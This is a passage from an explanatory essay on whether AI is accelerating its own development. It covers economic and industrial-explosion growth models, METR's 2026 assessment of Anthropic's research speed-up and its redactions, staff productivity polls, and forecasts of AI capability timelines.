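The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose argument Smith also summarises, disputes the first friction. He thinks AI research resembles the mathematics at which AI has recently excelled, because both reward persistence, connecting ideas from neighbouring fields, and practising on problems with checkable answers. This seems right for making training cheaper, where the measure of success is clear, but less convincing for deciding what a model should learn next, which is closer to the work Lambert has in mind.

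### The data that laboratories could release

Better statistical methods can't settle most of these disputes, because the missing numbers are inside the companies. Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories to publish:

- The compute used to train models since 2024, including later training stages, and measurements of algorithmic efficiency at several model sizes. These would replace the guess that efficiency triples each year and show how far better algorithms depend on larger training runs.
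- Yearly spending on research, divided between staff, data, experiments and AI labour, with researchers separated from engineers. This would give the weight of each input. For AI labour there is no public figure at all.
- Direct measures of what AI contributes, such as the share of technical advances it produces and how it performs on real training problems. A randomised trial could test how much faster staff work with a more capable model.

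A company could test whether labour can replace compute by assigning random amounts of each to its research teams. That would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers to estimate how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Partial disclosures are of limited use. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. The earlier share therefore can't have been above 1 per cent, but the current share could be, for example, 2 per cent or 50 per cent.

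METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave a fuller view, finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but said the details could help others go faster. The same objection applies to much of the economists' list. Confidential reporting to a regulator would partly avoid it, but would leave outside researchers with the same gaps.

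Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) reports that the forecasting group AI Futures Project and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano updated their forecasts in response to the METR report. These revisions concern when particular milestones will arrive and do not include new estimates of the elasticities. The 9 per cent figure and Naam's range both date from before the report.

In informal polls cited in the assessment, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, compared with the fourfold gain behind the 9 per cent estimate. Spread over the same 16 ECI points, a twelvefold gain would raise the estimate to 17 per cent a point, above the threshold. But the latest model is probably more than 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which would lower the figure. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports that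 METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and one person's speed isn't the same as the company's.

The doubled pace doesn't show that the acceleration is self-sustaining either, because Anthropic's outside inputs have also been growing. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay an OpenAI employee wrote in a personal capacity, cites some sceptics who say spending on compute has risen even faster than capability. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. But to estimate the loop's strength, economists would also need to know how much Anthropic added in staff, experiments and AI labour.

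## Industrial growth: models and the historical record

Software costs almost nothing to copy, but factories, power stations and robots take materials, energy and time to build.

AI could raise output by directing human workers, by designing better machines, and eventually by controlling robots that build more robots. Robot manufacturing is still a small industry. According to Epoch AI's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, robot production doubles about every three years on average, and it can't rise far above that trend until manufacturers open new factories. The supply of reducers, which are high-precision gear units, currently limits humanoid robot production to about 500,000 a year, or some 30 times present output. Epoch AI expects this limit to rise.

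### Software, chip design and chip factories

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) divides AI development into three feedback loops. The last column of the table shows how much further effective compute could grow, where effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips.

| Loop | What AI does | Main delay | Chance that this loop alone accelerates | Room before physical limits |
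|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves algorithms, data and training | Months, to train a new model | 50% | A trillion times |
| Chip technology | Designs better chips and better chip-making machines | Many months, to refit factories and print new chips | 65% | A million times |
| Chip production | Runs the robots that mine materials and build chip factories | Years, to build a factory | 80% | 100,000 times |

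They expect companies to automate the AI research loop first, then chip research, then chip production. AI laboratories can record their own staff at work and train AI on the records. Chip research is harder to automate because researchers often learn their skills through apprenticeship and have to test ideas on physical equipment. Building a chip factory is harder still because it involves an even wider range of jobs and robotics has advanced slowly.

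Acceleration becomes more likely as the loops become more physical, because they depend less on new ideas. Software progress accelerates only if doubling research effort more than doubles efficiency. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so even a small improvement in robot design makes the loop accelerate, unless raw materials become much harder to extract. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate a 90 per cent chance that all three loops together would eventually accelerate. They call their numbers very rough and do not account for regulation or war.

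An industrial explosion doesn't require a software explosion. In one scenario, the feedback loops in software and chip design are too weak to accelerate progress, so AI keeps improving at about its 2020–2024 pace and speeds up only once robots take over chip production. This slower route would also spread power more widely, because expanding chip production would involve miners, builders and energy suppliers in many countries, perhaps especially China and the Gulf states, whereas a software explosion could happen inside one American company.

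### How fast machines could copy themselves

The basic model of self-replicating machines is short. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, start from the case in which machines can do everything that workers do:

Y = AK + BL

Here *Y* is output, *K* is the stock of machines, *L* is the number of workers and *B* is output per worker. *A* is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If people reinvest a steady share of output, a constant *A* gives exponential growth, because a shortage of workers does not limit production. If *A* keeps rising, growth is super-exponential.

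Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, estimate how fast robots could multiply with today's physical technology and plentiful AI to control them. They do it in two ways:

- American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using about $5.4 trillion of physical capital. If all that value had been new capital, the stock would have doubled in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think AI management could make factories two to four times as productive, which brings the doubling time to a year or less.
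- A humanoid robot costs roughly $100,000. If it works day and night and is twice as productive as an average labourer on $40,000 a year, it does $240,000 of work a year and pays for itself in five months. That price assumes that the factory already exists. Allowing for new factories lengthens the doubling time to between one and two years, and cheaper AI labour shortens it again to about a year or less.

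Both calculations use today's prices, which would change if everybody tried to buy machines at once. The first also leaves out much of the supply chain, because a manufacturer's added value excludes the steel and electricity it buys. Expanding those supplies takes more mines and power stations.

The physicist Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, avoids that gap by using government input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. In *AI Industrial Takeoff Part 1*, he calculates how fast a fully automated economy could reproduce its own capital if it concentrated on the industries that matter most for growth. Binder (2026) summarises the result in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* as a doubling of output roughly every year. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* reduces the doubling time to between four and eight months, partly by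 assuming that equipment is cheaper but wears out sooner, and that each industry can use the cheapest production method from any period since 1947.

The agreement on a doubling time of about a year is weaker evidence than it seems, because Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder with helping to suggest their first method. Their confidence in that figure also varies. The main text gives about a year, but the appendix on initial speed ends with "a few years".

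These are all estimates of what full automation would make possible. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's podcast *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), in which Binder discusses his work, commented that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about whether one is likely. For comparison, the world's stock of factory robots most recently took six years to double. The fastest-growing manufactured goods, such as solar panels and smartphones, have at times doubled about every two years.

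Davidson and Hadshar expect a stage before robots take over in which AI directs human workers through phones and sensors, and they estimate that output could rise about tenfold. They multiply a twofold gain from more productive workers, a threefold gain from better-run firms and a twofold gain from office staff moving into manual work, then round the result down from twelve. This would be a one-time gain. The threefold figure assumes that an average firm could nearly match the best ones, but some of the best firms are ahead because of location or market power, which better management can't copy.

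### When the doubling time shrinks

Capital that doubles every year still grows only exponentially, so an industrial explosion becomes super-exponential only if the doubling time keeps shrinking.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate how fast the doubling time for robots might shrink from experience curves, which show how costs fall as an industry produces more. If robots become half as expensive to make, the same factories can produce them twice as fast. Across the whole economy, production has had to double about three times for costs to halve. For robots, Davidson and Hadshar think it will take between one and five doublings.

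The table starts with capital that doubles in a year. In the middle column, the doubling time halves after every three doublings. The last column also keeps the doubling time from falling below six months, assuming that a new factory takes that long to build and that each existing factory can build only one copy of itself at a time.

| | Constant doubling time | Shrinking doubling time | Shrinking, with a six-month floor |
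|---|---|---|---|
| Doublings 1 to 3 | 36 months | 36 months | 36 months |
| Doublings 4 to 6 | 36 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| Doublings 7 to 9 | 36 months | 9 months | 18 months |
| Doublings 10 to 12 | 36 months | 4.5 months | 18 months |
| Time to reach 4,096 times the starting capital | 12 years | 5.6 years | 7.5 years |

If the middle pattern never stopped, capital would become infinite after six years. With the floor, growth is exponential again from the fourth doubling onwards.

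Davidson and Hadshar think the doubling time could eventually fall to days or weeks. Fruit flies, which have brains and behave in fairly complex ways, can double their numbers in days, and rats can do so in about six weeks. To check whether robots would run out of energy first, they calculate that 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 100 trillion humanoid robots. Manufacturers have made fewer than 100,000, so there is room for about 30 doublings. If every three doublings halved the cost, the doubling time would fall from a year to a few hours.

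That result depends heavily on starting with so few robots. The first 16 doublings would only bring the number of robots close to the number of people. The rest of the world's industrial capital is already large. If its energy use grew in step with its size, it could double only about 12 times before it needed as much energy as all the sunlight reaching the ground. Over 12 doublings, the same experience curve cuts the doubling time from a year to about three weeks. If each halving of the doubling time took five doublings, it would fall to a little over two months. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that factories, machines or infrastructure with a less favourable experience curve could slow the growth in robots.

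### Research sectors that feed one another

Robots copying themselves are one source of faster growth. Research is another, because many people can use an idea at once. Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* explains the reasoning behind semi-endogenous growth models, which include Jones's equation. Doubling the number of workers and machines should double output even without new ideas. The extra workers also make discoveries that everyone can use, so output more than doubles.

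Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend this model to a network of research sectors. Progress in one sector makes research in others more productive. For example, better chips allow more software experiments. Higher economic output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning super-exponential, if these technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

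Feedback loops that are each too weak to accelerate progress alone can do so together. In a hypothetical example, each doubling of software or hardware technology adds enough research capacity for 0.5 further doublings in the same sector and 0.4 in the other. If both technologies double, each sector can then achieve another 0.9 doublings, so progress slows. If the extra output also funds research worth 0.2 doublings in each sector, the total rises to 1.1 and progress accelerates. A laboratory could therefore be below the software-only threshold for acceleration while belonging to an economy that is above the economy-wide threshold.

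Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also run a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. If AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, the simulation reaches a singularity within six years.

The simulation assumes this automation, so the six years are not a forecast from today. Uncertainty about past software progress also makes the calibration uncertain. Any minimum generation time would rule out the singularity, though growth could still be very fast after six years.

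The effect of automating 5 per cent of the work depends on whether the automated work can substitute for the rest. In the multiplicative formula that Davidson and Houlden used, a millionfold increase in AI labour with a weight of 5 per cent doubles research effort. Under Amdahl's law, the gain is only about 5 per cent. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues reply that such bottlenecks don't overturn their result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. That is reasonable, but it requires the automated share to keep growing. If the share stayed at 5 per cent, growth could be much slower.

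### A million years of population growth

The historical record is a different kind of evidence because it covers the whole economy and requires no assumptions about robots. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer compared estimates of world population since one million BC with its growth rate. For most of that time, the growth rate was higher when the population was larger.

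Kremer explained this with two assumptions. More people have more ideas, so technology improves at a rate proportional to the population. Better technology also feeds more people, so the population rises until food is scarce again. Together these make the population's percentage growth rate proportional to its size:

dn/dt = kn²

This is the power law from the section on mathematics with an exponent of 2, so the population reaches infinity at a finite date. A population that follows this rule and is currently growing by 2 per cent a year becomes infinite after 50 years (1/0.02).

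To test his theory without relying on the shape of one curve, Kremer also compared populations that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500, the largest region, Eurasia and Africa, had the most advanced technology, followed in order by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. His theory predicts this order, though these few regions also differed in climate, crops and animals.

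World population no longer follows the faster-than-exponential curve. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a similar curve in the journal *Science*, and their formula gave an infinite population on Friday, 13 November 2026. For early October 2026, it gives about 1.7 trillion people, while the actual population is a little over 8 billion.

Kremer's second assumption no longer held. As people became richer, they had fewer children, so better technology no longer produced a larger population. Population growth peaked at just over 2 per cent a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1 per cent. Kremer had allowed for this with a version of his model in which birth rates fall at high incomes.

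David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) fits an equation with random shocks to estimates of gross world product since 10,000 BC. In the fitted model, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047. Output grew faster in the nineteenth century than the model implies, and more slowly in recent decades. Roodman treats the infinity as a sign that the process is unstable, not as a prediction.

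The argument for applying this history to AI is that AI could restore the link between higher output and more workers. A richer society doesn't have more children, but it can buy more chips and run more AI workers on them. Ideas would then again lead to more output, more workers and more ideas. The historical growth curve can't show whether AI workers would substitute well enough for people, which is the main point in dispute.

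The data also fit other patterns. Estimates of ancient populations and incomes are rough, and a few of them can determine the shape of the curve. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, the economist Robin Hanson describes human history as three periods of exponential growth. Output doubled about every 250,000 years among foragers, every 1,000 years among farmers and every 15 years in the industrial era.

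On this reading, the growth rate jumps to a new level and stays there, with no asymptote. If another jump were as large as the last two, the economy would double every three to twelve weeks, though two jumps are limited evidence for predicting a third. If growth instead followed a smooth curve, a growth rate that keeps rising would be the sign to watch for. Separate jumps could leave much less warning, because growth in the old period is a poor guide to when the new one will start.

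### What could hold output back

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments about whether AI could cause explosive economic growth. They defined this as growth about ten times as fast as in recent decades, or roughly 30 per cent a year. They considered nine objections and judged most of them unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth is plausible if AI can do most human work, but that nobody should be highly confident of it. Regulation and physical bottlenecks were among the biggest uncertainties.

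Aghion, Jones and Jones raised a more general objection in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. If people need many different goods and services, the ones that are hard to improve limit total output. Farmers and manufacturers became much more productive in the twentieth century, so food and factory goods became cheaper and their share of spending fell. People spent more on services such as health care and education, where productivity rose slowly. AI could likewise make software almost free without making the economy grow much faster.

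This objection is strong as long as some essential work still needs people. It weakens if automation keeps extending to the slow tasks, and fails if machines can eventually do all of them. Trammell and Korinek add that the industries that make machines could grow rapidly even if consumer services didn't. Households might then notice little change while the stock of robots, chips and weapons multiplied.

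Energy limits would end an industrial explosion but probably not prevent one from starting. Trammell and Korinek note that people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. If energy use doubled every year, it would match that rate in about 12 years. Using much more energy than the Earth receives from the sun would make the planet too hot to live on.

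Scarce land or materials can rule out super-exponential growth much earlier, but still allow very fast growth. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, a fixed resource such as land receives 5 per cent of income. If technology improves by 1 per cent a year, a conventional economy with a fixed workforce grows by about 1.5 per cent a year. If production is fully automated, growth rises to 20 per cent a year and stays there. Growth could still accelerate if AI also made technology improve faster.

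Defenders of rapid growth reply to worries about particular materials by pointing to past shortages, which companies overcame with better mining and substitutes. But those companies had decades to adapt, and no industry has had to find substitutes while demand for its inputs doubled every year.

Construction time matters more as growth speeds up, as Binder also found. In a simple model, each unit of capital makes *A* new units a year, but they start work only after a construction time of *T* years. The growth rate *g* then satisfies g = A·e^(−gT). If *A* is 1 and *T* is one year, capital doubles about every 15 months. Making capital 100 times as productive shortens the doubling time only to about two and a half months. Without the delay, the same improvement would cut it from about eight months to two and a half days. Faster construction would help, and some companies have built large factories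 in under a year, but builders would have to keep finding ways to save time.

Governments could also slow expansion by refusing permits, limiting the use of robots or restricting power supplies. Competition between countries would weaken such limits, since a state that allowed faster growth could gain a military lead. But governments can see factories and power stations much more easily than a new training method, and they have more time to respond. During a 90-day review, industrial capital would grow by about 19 per cent if it doubled every year, and would more than quadruple if it doubled every six weeks.

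## Measurements inside AI laboratories

Outsiders can count new factories, but they depend on a laboratory's own records to learn how fast its research is going. METR had unusually wide access to such records for its assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They investigated whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI.

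Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, figures on training compute and staff numbers, estimates of algorithmic progress, and interviews with about 15 employees. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so its findings about them depend on Anthropic's scores.

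Those models matter because a laboratory can use a model for research long before customers see it, or without ever selling it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training finished between July and October 2026. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.

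### About twice as fast

METR's main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. After October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. According to Brinsa, it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. When METR varied its assumption about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The estimate was 1.4 when models from all developers were included. Bot Mutiny reports METR's suggestion that this figure may be lower because the index understates Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

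Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look like an acceleration. If the company's normal pace was 25 per cent higher than in the baseline period, the ratio falls from 1.9 to about 1.5.

The AECI favours tasks that a computer or a language model can grade, and faster progress on these may not carry over to messier work. It could also understate improvement, because models are getting close to the top scores on more and more of Anthropic's benchmarks. METR adds that growth in the index has sometimes understated the growth in real-world impact.

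METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence that Anthropic did not let it publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. METR had reasons to expect a smaller speedup. Research has diminishing returns and relies heavily on growing compute, so a clear acceleration would probably require a remarkable increase in some other input.

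### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the most obvious outside input, was not the cause. Other outside inputs, such as hiring and compute for experiments, remain possible causes. One researcher said colleagues now try many more ideas, including experiments they would once have skipped because coding each one took a day or two. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

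METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025, but guesses that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it by October 2026. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the figure.

If the pace rose from 1 to 2, an 80 per cent share means AI contributed 0.8 of the increase. Without AI, Anthropic would be working at 1.2 times its old pace, so AI multiplies its pace by about 1.7 (2 / 1.2).

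Most of this gain comes from people using AI as an assistant. METR reports that AI can't yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, although researchers described "signs of life" there. METR therefore measured recursive self-improvement in the broad sense, which still involves people and is far from the fully automated research of the boundary case.

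METR also looked for anything that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data, but it is not confident in that conclusion because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. This finding bears most directly on Lambert's and Naam's doubts, but outsiders can do little to check it because Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

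The redactions also cover key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts for future models. METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had removed something and whether a finding depended on it, but not what it was. Bot Mutiny lists further weaknesses in the process. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work. METR itself notes that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

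Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. But according to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

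In a statement carried by ETV Bharat, McCandlish promised a further report within weeks that would include Anthropic's own analysis of its speed. On 10 November the company told investors that it had met its own safety threshold for a doubled pace. But Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build, not on what it had observed in current models.

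### A faster rate or a rising one

A single year of data can't show whether a pace that has doubled once will stay at the new level or keep rising, as the boundary case requires.

The table shows three hypothetical histories that agree with METR's headline. Each entry is the total progress since October 2025, measured in years of progress at the earlier pace. In the first history, the pace doubles for a year and then returns to normal. In the second, it doubles and stays doubled. In the third, it rises linearly from the earlier pace, reaching three times that pace after one year and five times after two.

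| Time since October 2025 | Temporary doubling | Permanent doubling | Steadily rising pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| 12 months | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 18 months | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.75 |
| 24 months | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |

After a year the totals are identical. The only difference so far is at six months, when the third history is behind by three months of ordinary progress. If the index used to rise by 15 points a year, that gap is less than four points, and it has to be estimated from a handful of models with uncertain scores. Six months later, in April 2027, the second and third histories would be about 11 points apart, which is much easier to detect.

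If each index point represents a fixed percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency, as in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, permanently doubling the pace still produces exponential growth, but at a higher rate. The third history grows faster than exponentially but never reaches infinity.

METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is consistent with all three. METR does list signs that some growth rates have risen further recently as a reason its estimate could be too low. Successive estimates have also risen. Mowshowitz recalls that Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's report, gave at least 1.5. The documentation for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, and Infobae reports that METR's 1.9 is higher because it included newer, unreleased models. If the pace had doubled once and then held steady, newer models would raise the estimate only by chance. But the first figure is only a lower bound,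 and all three estimates use much of the same data.

The newer models make it less likely that the jump was temporary. Mowshowitz thinks that the public models alone are consistent with a single leap around Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace, but that the internal models are not.

A new technique can also speed up progress without any feedback from AI to research. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of capability. It fitted several curves to past data, including a straight line and a hyperbola, and tested how well each predicted results left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Laboratories can introduce reasoning models only once, so the evidence for continuing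 acceleration would be stronger if the hyperbola still gave the best predictions on data from after their introduction.

METR, or another evaluator with similar access, could settle more of this by repeating its measurement every few months with the same method and harder benchmarks. It would also need the following:

- The growth in Anthropic's other inputs, such as staff and experiment compute, to test whether the acceleration is self-sustaining.
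- Generation times. The training runs of Models 2, 3 and 4 finished within about four months, but the runs may have overlapped, and the dates don't reveal which model helped to build which.
- A measure that doesn't depend on a choice of test tasks. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI has published how the perplexity of its models improved over time, and has asked other laboratories to do the same. Perplexity is a measure of how badly a model predicts text. It covers only the first stage of training, and it also falls when a company uses more compute.
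- A record of deliberate delays. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic has moved the start of its next large training run from November to January. After training any model that advances the frontier, it will also wait 14 days before using that model for capabilities research.

The delays could lower the measured pace even while the underlying feedback grew stronger. An analyst who didn't know about them might conclude that the acceleration had ended. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can confirm when the run begins, so correcting for the delays would also depend on what Anthropic reports.

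### Code and automation shares

Most figures that laboratories publish measure activity. By May 2026, Claude was responsible for more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its software, according to company figures in BestHub's *When AI Accelerates Its Own Development, Where Do New Bottlenecks Appear?*. Anthropic also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024.

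These numbers suggest that Claude's code added to what people wrote and did not simply replace it. A fifth of eight times the old output is 1.6 times the old output, so people may be writing as much code as before. The gain therefore depends on how much Claude's code is worth.

Kwa (2026) tried to convert the eightfold figure into research output. He concludes that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done. The multiplicative formula from the section on economic models helps explain this. If code has a weight of one third in research, eight times the code doubles the output, because the cube root of 8 is 2. Kwa adds that others at METR disagree, and that Claude, but no other person, checked his mathematics.

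In a comment on Kwa's note, a reader raised a problem for the case in which research needs code and thinking in fixed proportions. A researcher who used to spend half of each week coding could at most double both, even if coding became instantaneous. The researcher would then not merge eight times as much code unless much of it were wasted. So the eightfold figure may partly reflect longer programs, or programs that people would not have bothered to write before.

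Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, is an attempt to measure research more directly. By this measure, Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The rise indicates that Claude's role is changing quickly, but it does not show that research is speeding up. The index would be just as high if Claude led that work no faster or better than people would have.

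OpenAI said in the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct it and set the research priorities. OpenAI made the measurements itself, and Help Net Security reported that over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed a person to step in. The system may still save a great deal of time, but OpenAI's claim is about what it can do and includes no figure for how much faster OpenAI's models improve.

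### Asking staff, and timing them

The largest numbers come from staff polls. In October, Anthropic employees reported an average gain of about 12 times, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. They answered by adding emoji to a Slack message. METR's own survey found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times.

Outside estimates have also been lower than the fourfold gain Anthropic's staff reported in April. *My picture of the present in AI*, written just before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, put the speed-up in research engineering at about 1.4 times at the start of 2026 and about 1.6 times a little later at OpenAI and Anthropic.

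METR (2026) had already criticised this kind of evidence in its May review of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and because earlier research had found that people answer such questions inaccurately. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research well before automating all of it.

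A randomised trial can measure how AI tools affect developers' speed without relying on people's estimates. METR ran one in early 2025 with experienced open-source developers and found that AI tools made them 20 per cent slower. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which METR began in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The developers listed the tasks they planned to do, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task, and the developers recorded how long each one took.

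The second trial became less reliable as AI tools improved. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and those who gained most from it were presumably the most likely to refuse, so the measured speed-up was probably too small. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who volunteered. Some developers ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. A laboratory could require its own staff to take part, but work would be slower on the tasks where it forbade AI.

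### From a faster researcher to a faster company

A twelvefold gain for each researcher and a twofold gain for the company can both be accurate. A researcher who can test only one idea a week picks the most promising one. With AI, the same researcher might test 12 a week, including many that were not worth a day's work before.

If the second-best idea is worth half as much as the best, the third a third as much, and so on, twelve experiments are worth 3.1 times as much as one. Colleagues are also testing more ideas, and some of these overlap. If duplication is as strong as in the earlier examples (λ = 0.6), discoveries come about twice as fast (3.1^0.6 ≈ 2). These numbers are invented, so the match with METR's estimate is a coincidence, but each step corresponds to something that happens in real laboratories.

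The way people answer a poll widens the gap. An employee estimating how long this week's work would have taken without AI may count the full time for all 12 experiments, although nobody would have run most of them without AI. People also move towards tasks that AI does well, so the poll typically covers tasks where AI helps more than usual.

Other delays come from outside the individual's work. Brinsa points out that an experiment that now takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run, and that ten quick experiments can yield nothing worth keeping. The six-to-one ratio between personal and company-wide gains would shrink if AI also became better at choosing experiments or could learn as much from smaller ones.

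### Agents working alone

Kirgis and colleagues tested that kind of judgement from outside the laboratories in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents could not have seen the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors examined the results and rejected both. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the outcome was similar.

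The agents could write the code and run the experiments, but they could not produce a finding that an expert would accept. This fits METR's account of October, in which AI speeds up research mainly by assisting researchers.

Two cases are a small sample, though, and authors who have spent months on a question may be reluctant to accept a different answer. Both models are also older than the internal Anthropic models that METR studied. The test would be more informative if Kirgis and colleagues repeated it with each new generation, had judges compare the agents' papers with human ones without knowing which were which, and recorded how much compute the agents used. A rising acceptance rate would be direct evidence that AI was taking over the part of research that people still do.

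## Forecasts and expert surveys

To turn measurements like these into dates, forecasters have to assume how a trend will continue. Assuming super-exponential growth can affect the date more than the measurements do.

Suppose the best AI model has a time horizon of 16 hours, and a forecaster wants to know when a model will reach 2,000 hours, about a working year. That takes about seven doublings, or about 28 months if each doubling takes four months. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, the seven doublings take about 21 months. The doubling times are then 4, 3.6, 3.24 months and so on, and even an infinite number of them adds up to only 40 months (4 / 0.1).

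| Each doubling is shorter than the last by | Three doublings take | Seven doublings take | Horizon becomes infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.0 months | 28 months | never |
| 5% | 11.4 months | 24 months | 80 months |
| 10% | 10.8 months | 21 months | 40 months |
| 15% | 10.3 months | 18 months | 27 months |

The asymptote comes from the assumption rather than the data. After three doublings, the four curves are less than two months apart, which is too small a gap to detect with a few models with uncertain horizons.

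Today's capability also has surprisingly little effect on the timing. If the horizon started at one minute, the 10 per cent curve would still become infinite after 40 months, and it would pass 2,000 hours, or one working year, after 33. Starting from this horizon, which is almost a thousand times shorter, delays the working-year milestone by only a year. With constant four-month doublings, the delay would be more than three years.

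Any milestone defined as a time horizon, however long, arrives before the asymptote, though an infinite horizon would not mean infinite intelligence. The extrapolation by Chan and colleagues has the same structure.

Doubling times could plausibly get shorter, because AI may speed up AI research and a system that can carry out a year's work may need few new skills to carry out two years' work. *METR Time Horizons* describes how METR's estimates of growth rose from about 3.3-fold to about tenfold a year. But it predicts that growth will slow, making doubling times longer, once reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks and get a score, takes up a sizeable share of training compute.

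### AI 2027 and the dispute over its curve

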